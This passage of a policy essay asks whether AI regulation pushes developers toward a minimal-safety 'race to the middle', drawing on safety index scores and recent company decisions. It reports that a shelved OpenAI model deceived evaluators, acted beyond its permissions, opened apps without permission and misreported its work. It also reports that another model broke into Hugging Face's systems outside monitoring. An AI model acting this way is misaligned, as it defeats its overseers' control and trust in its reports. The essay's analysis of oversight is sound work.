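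The signatory also needs to know the reference model in detail, so it normally has to use one of its own, though a competitor's model might qualify if its weights were public. The provision therefore gives developers little room to justify a model's safety by comparing it with a competitor's. It also means evaluators don't have to test every minor update.

Comparing each new model with the one before it could still weaken the safety standard. Suppose the allowed margin is 2 points on a 100-point scale of danger, and a developer releases ten models in a row, each 2 points more dangerous than the last. No single step exceeds the margin, but the tenth model is 20 points more dangerous than the original. If the developer had to compare all ten with the original, the tenth could be at most 2 points worse. It therefore matters that the AI Office accepts a model as a reference only if it was fully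 assessed without relying on a comparison.

A second problem is that an old reference model may have passed tests that missed abilities nobody was looking for at the time. A new model could match its scores on those tests and be much more dangerous in other respects. Periodically retesting the reference model would help.

### A laggard, a cluster or a wide spread?

Outside groups have scored developers' safety practices for several years, which makes it possible to look for a race to the middle. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its *AI Safety Index* about twice a year. A panel of experts, seven in the latest edition, grades each company on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The table adds scores from the July and December 2025 editions.

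| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

If developers were settling just above the worst, one company would have a very low score and most of the others would score slightly higher. The scores came closest to this pattern in December 2025, when five companies scored between 0.98 and 1.17. But none of the five was clearly the worst, and the three leaders scored about a point or more above them. By July 2026, the same five ranged from 0.47 to 1.32.

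The leaders' scores didn't drift downwards either. The lowest score fell from 0.98 to 0.33 between the last two editions, partly because Mistral joined the index, but none of the top three lost more than 0.07. Six of the seven companies in both the first and last columns improved over the year, while xAI lost almost half its score.

The scores vary widely, but I would put limited weight on this because the index can miss the kind of change we would worry about. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and its overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66. The reviewers noticed and told the company to reverse the change. But such a promise is a small part of an index with 37 indicators, and the institute had added two indicators since the previous edition.

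### What a good score rewards

A company can raise its score by publishing more about what it does. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the panel relies on public documents and an optional survey. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that only five of the eight companies returned the survey for the December edition.

Suppose two developers are equally safe, but one shares information as well as Anthropic (a B+, worth 3.3) and the other as badly as Mistral (a D−, worth 0.7). If the index's six areas counted equally, this difference alone would put the first developer 0.43 points ahead overall, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

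The grades for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, are quite different from the overall scores. The best is a D+, and six of the nine companies get an F. A regulator that ranked developers on this area alone would have six companies tied for last. If it had the staff for only one case, each of the six would probably avoid enforcement.

Other scorecards also show a wide spread. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their models. In 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which is consistent with companies copying their more secretive competitors. But growing secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the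 researchers also changed the indicators and the set of companies between the two editions.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The zeros may mean the companies did nothing or that they kept their security measures secret, which can be a sensible precaution.

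None of these scorecards carries a fine. The Future of Life Institute hopes that publishing the comparison will put reputational pressure on companies, and for some it may. But how developers respond to a bad grade is weak evidence of how they would respond if the lowest grade brought a fine of 3% of their turnover.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

The clearest example of conduct that counts against the worry is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking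 back.

*"More Deceptive Than Predecessor"* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model did only the tasks it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done. OpenAI was therefore comparing the model with its own earlier work, not with a competitor's. OpenAI's safety score was far above those of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so if it had only wanted to avoid being the worst, it could have released the model.

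By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could go on selling it, so it probably lost less than a company with nothing new to offer would have.

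OpenAI had made other sacrifices that summer. After one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin. It also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need. The model that escaped had not been under this monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

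These are large expenses for a developer that already ranked second in the Future of Life Institute's July index. But they followed an embarrassing failure, so they are better evidence that OpenAI responds to its own accidents than that it has a settled policy of exceeding its rivals on safety.

Commercial motives could also explain the September decision. A model that lies about its work and opens applications without permission is a bad product, and business customers would soon have noticed. OpenAI might have held the model back even if it didn't care about catastrophes.

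### Can competition push safety up?

Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top". If one developer shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, customers and employees will expect the same of its competitors, which then have to catch up. On this view, comparison between developers is useful because each one measures itself against the best of the others instead of the worst.

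AI developers sometimes measure their safety against one another. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Anthropic has likewise promised to copy a competitor's better safeguards if they cost about the same.

But the race to the top is slow, and some developers have not kept up. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and Meta followed 17 months later. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling four of the nine companies in its index to publish a full framework. It also noted that five American developers had published or expanded theirs as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, which suggests that legislation was part of the reason.

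Another weakness in the argument is that customers can judge reliability much better than they can judge protection from rare disasters. Suppose a business tries two developers' models, giving each 1,000 tasks a day. One model fails 1% of the time and the other 3%, so the business sees about 10 failures from the first and 30 from the second, and knows which to buy by the end of the day. Now suppose the first developer has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the second a one-in-100 chance. There is about a 99% chance that neither causes one in the first year, in which case the business learns almost nothing about which developer is safer.

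Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the model, so even a well-informed customer would pay only for the part of the protection that benefits them.

Customer pressure should therefore work best on problems that are both annoying and dangerous, such as the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, and worst on safeguards that customers never see. The low scores for protecting model weights fit this, since a customer gets the same answers whether or not a thief could copy the model.

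The leading developers seem to doubt that competition is enough. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry. According to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before they cross each agreed limit, but the proposal doesn't yet specify the first limit or how to pass the check. Such agreements may also need legal protection, because competitors that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a waiver in the United States.

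### Separating enforcement from everything else

Almost all of this happened before any regulator's choice of targets could have had much influence. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53 and more than a year before the European Commission could fine anyone. Fear of being targeted as the worst developer therefore can't explain the exception, though OpenAI may have feared losing customers to a less careful competitor.

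The safety scores have the same limitation. The latest index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, when California's law had been in force for only five months and the Commission was still two months from gaining its power to fine model makers. The scores therefore reflect how developers behave when they expect little enforcement, and can serve as a baseline for later comparison.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five weeks after the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The company may have wanted to avoid giving the office another reason to investigate. But it was also recovering from the Hugging Face break-in, its customers would have disliked the model, and its own staff had judged the model unsafe. Any of these reasons could have been enough, and it's impossible to tell from a single decision which one was.

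A better test will be possible once the Commission penalises a developer. Researchers could look at companies that the Commission left alone and compare the safety practices that the decision clearly covers with similar ones that it doesn't. Suppose the Commission fines a developer for securing its test environments badly. If other developers' scores then rise by 10 points for securing test environments and by 4 for screening out dangerous requests, the general trend probably accounts for about 4 of the 10 points and the fine for the other 6. If both scores rise by 4, the fine probably made little difference.

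The test would also have to separate developers by how they ranked before the fine. An average rise of 6 points could come entirely from the second-worst company, which now fears being fined next, while those in the middle of the ranking change nothing. With about ten developers, one unusual company could easily distort the result, so researchers would need several enforcement decisions to trust the pattern. They would also need detailed measurements from before the first decision, so someone has to start collecting them now.
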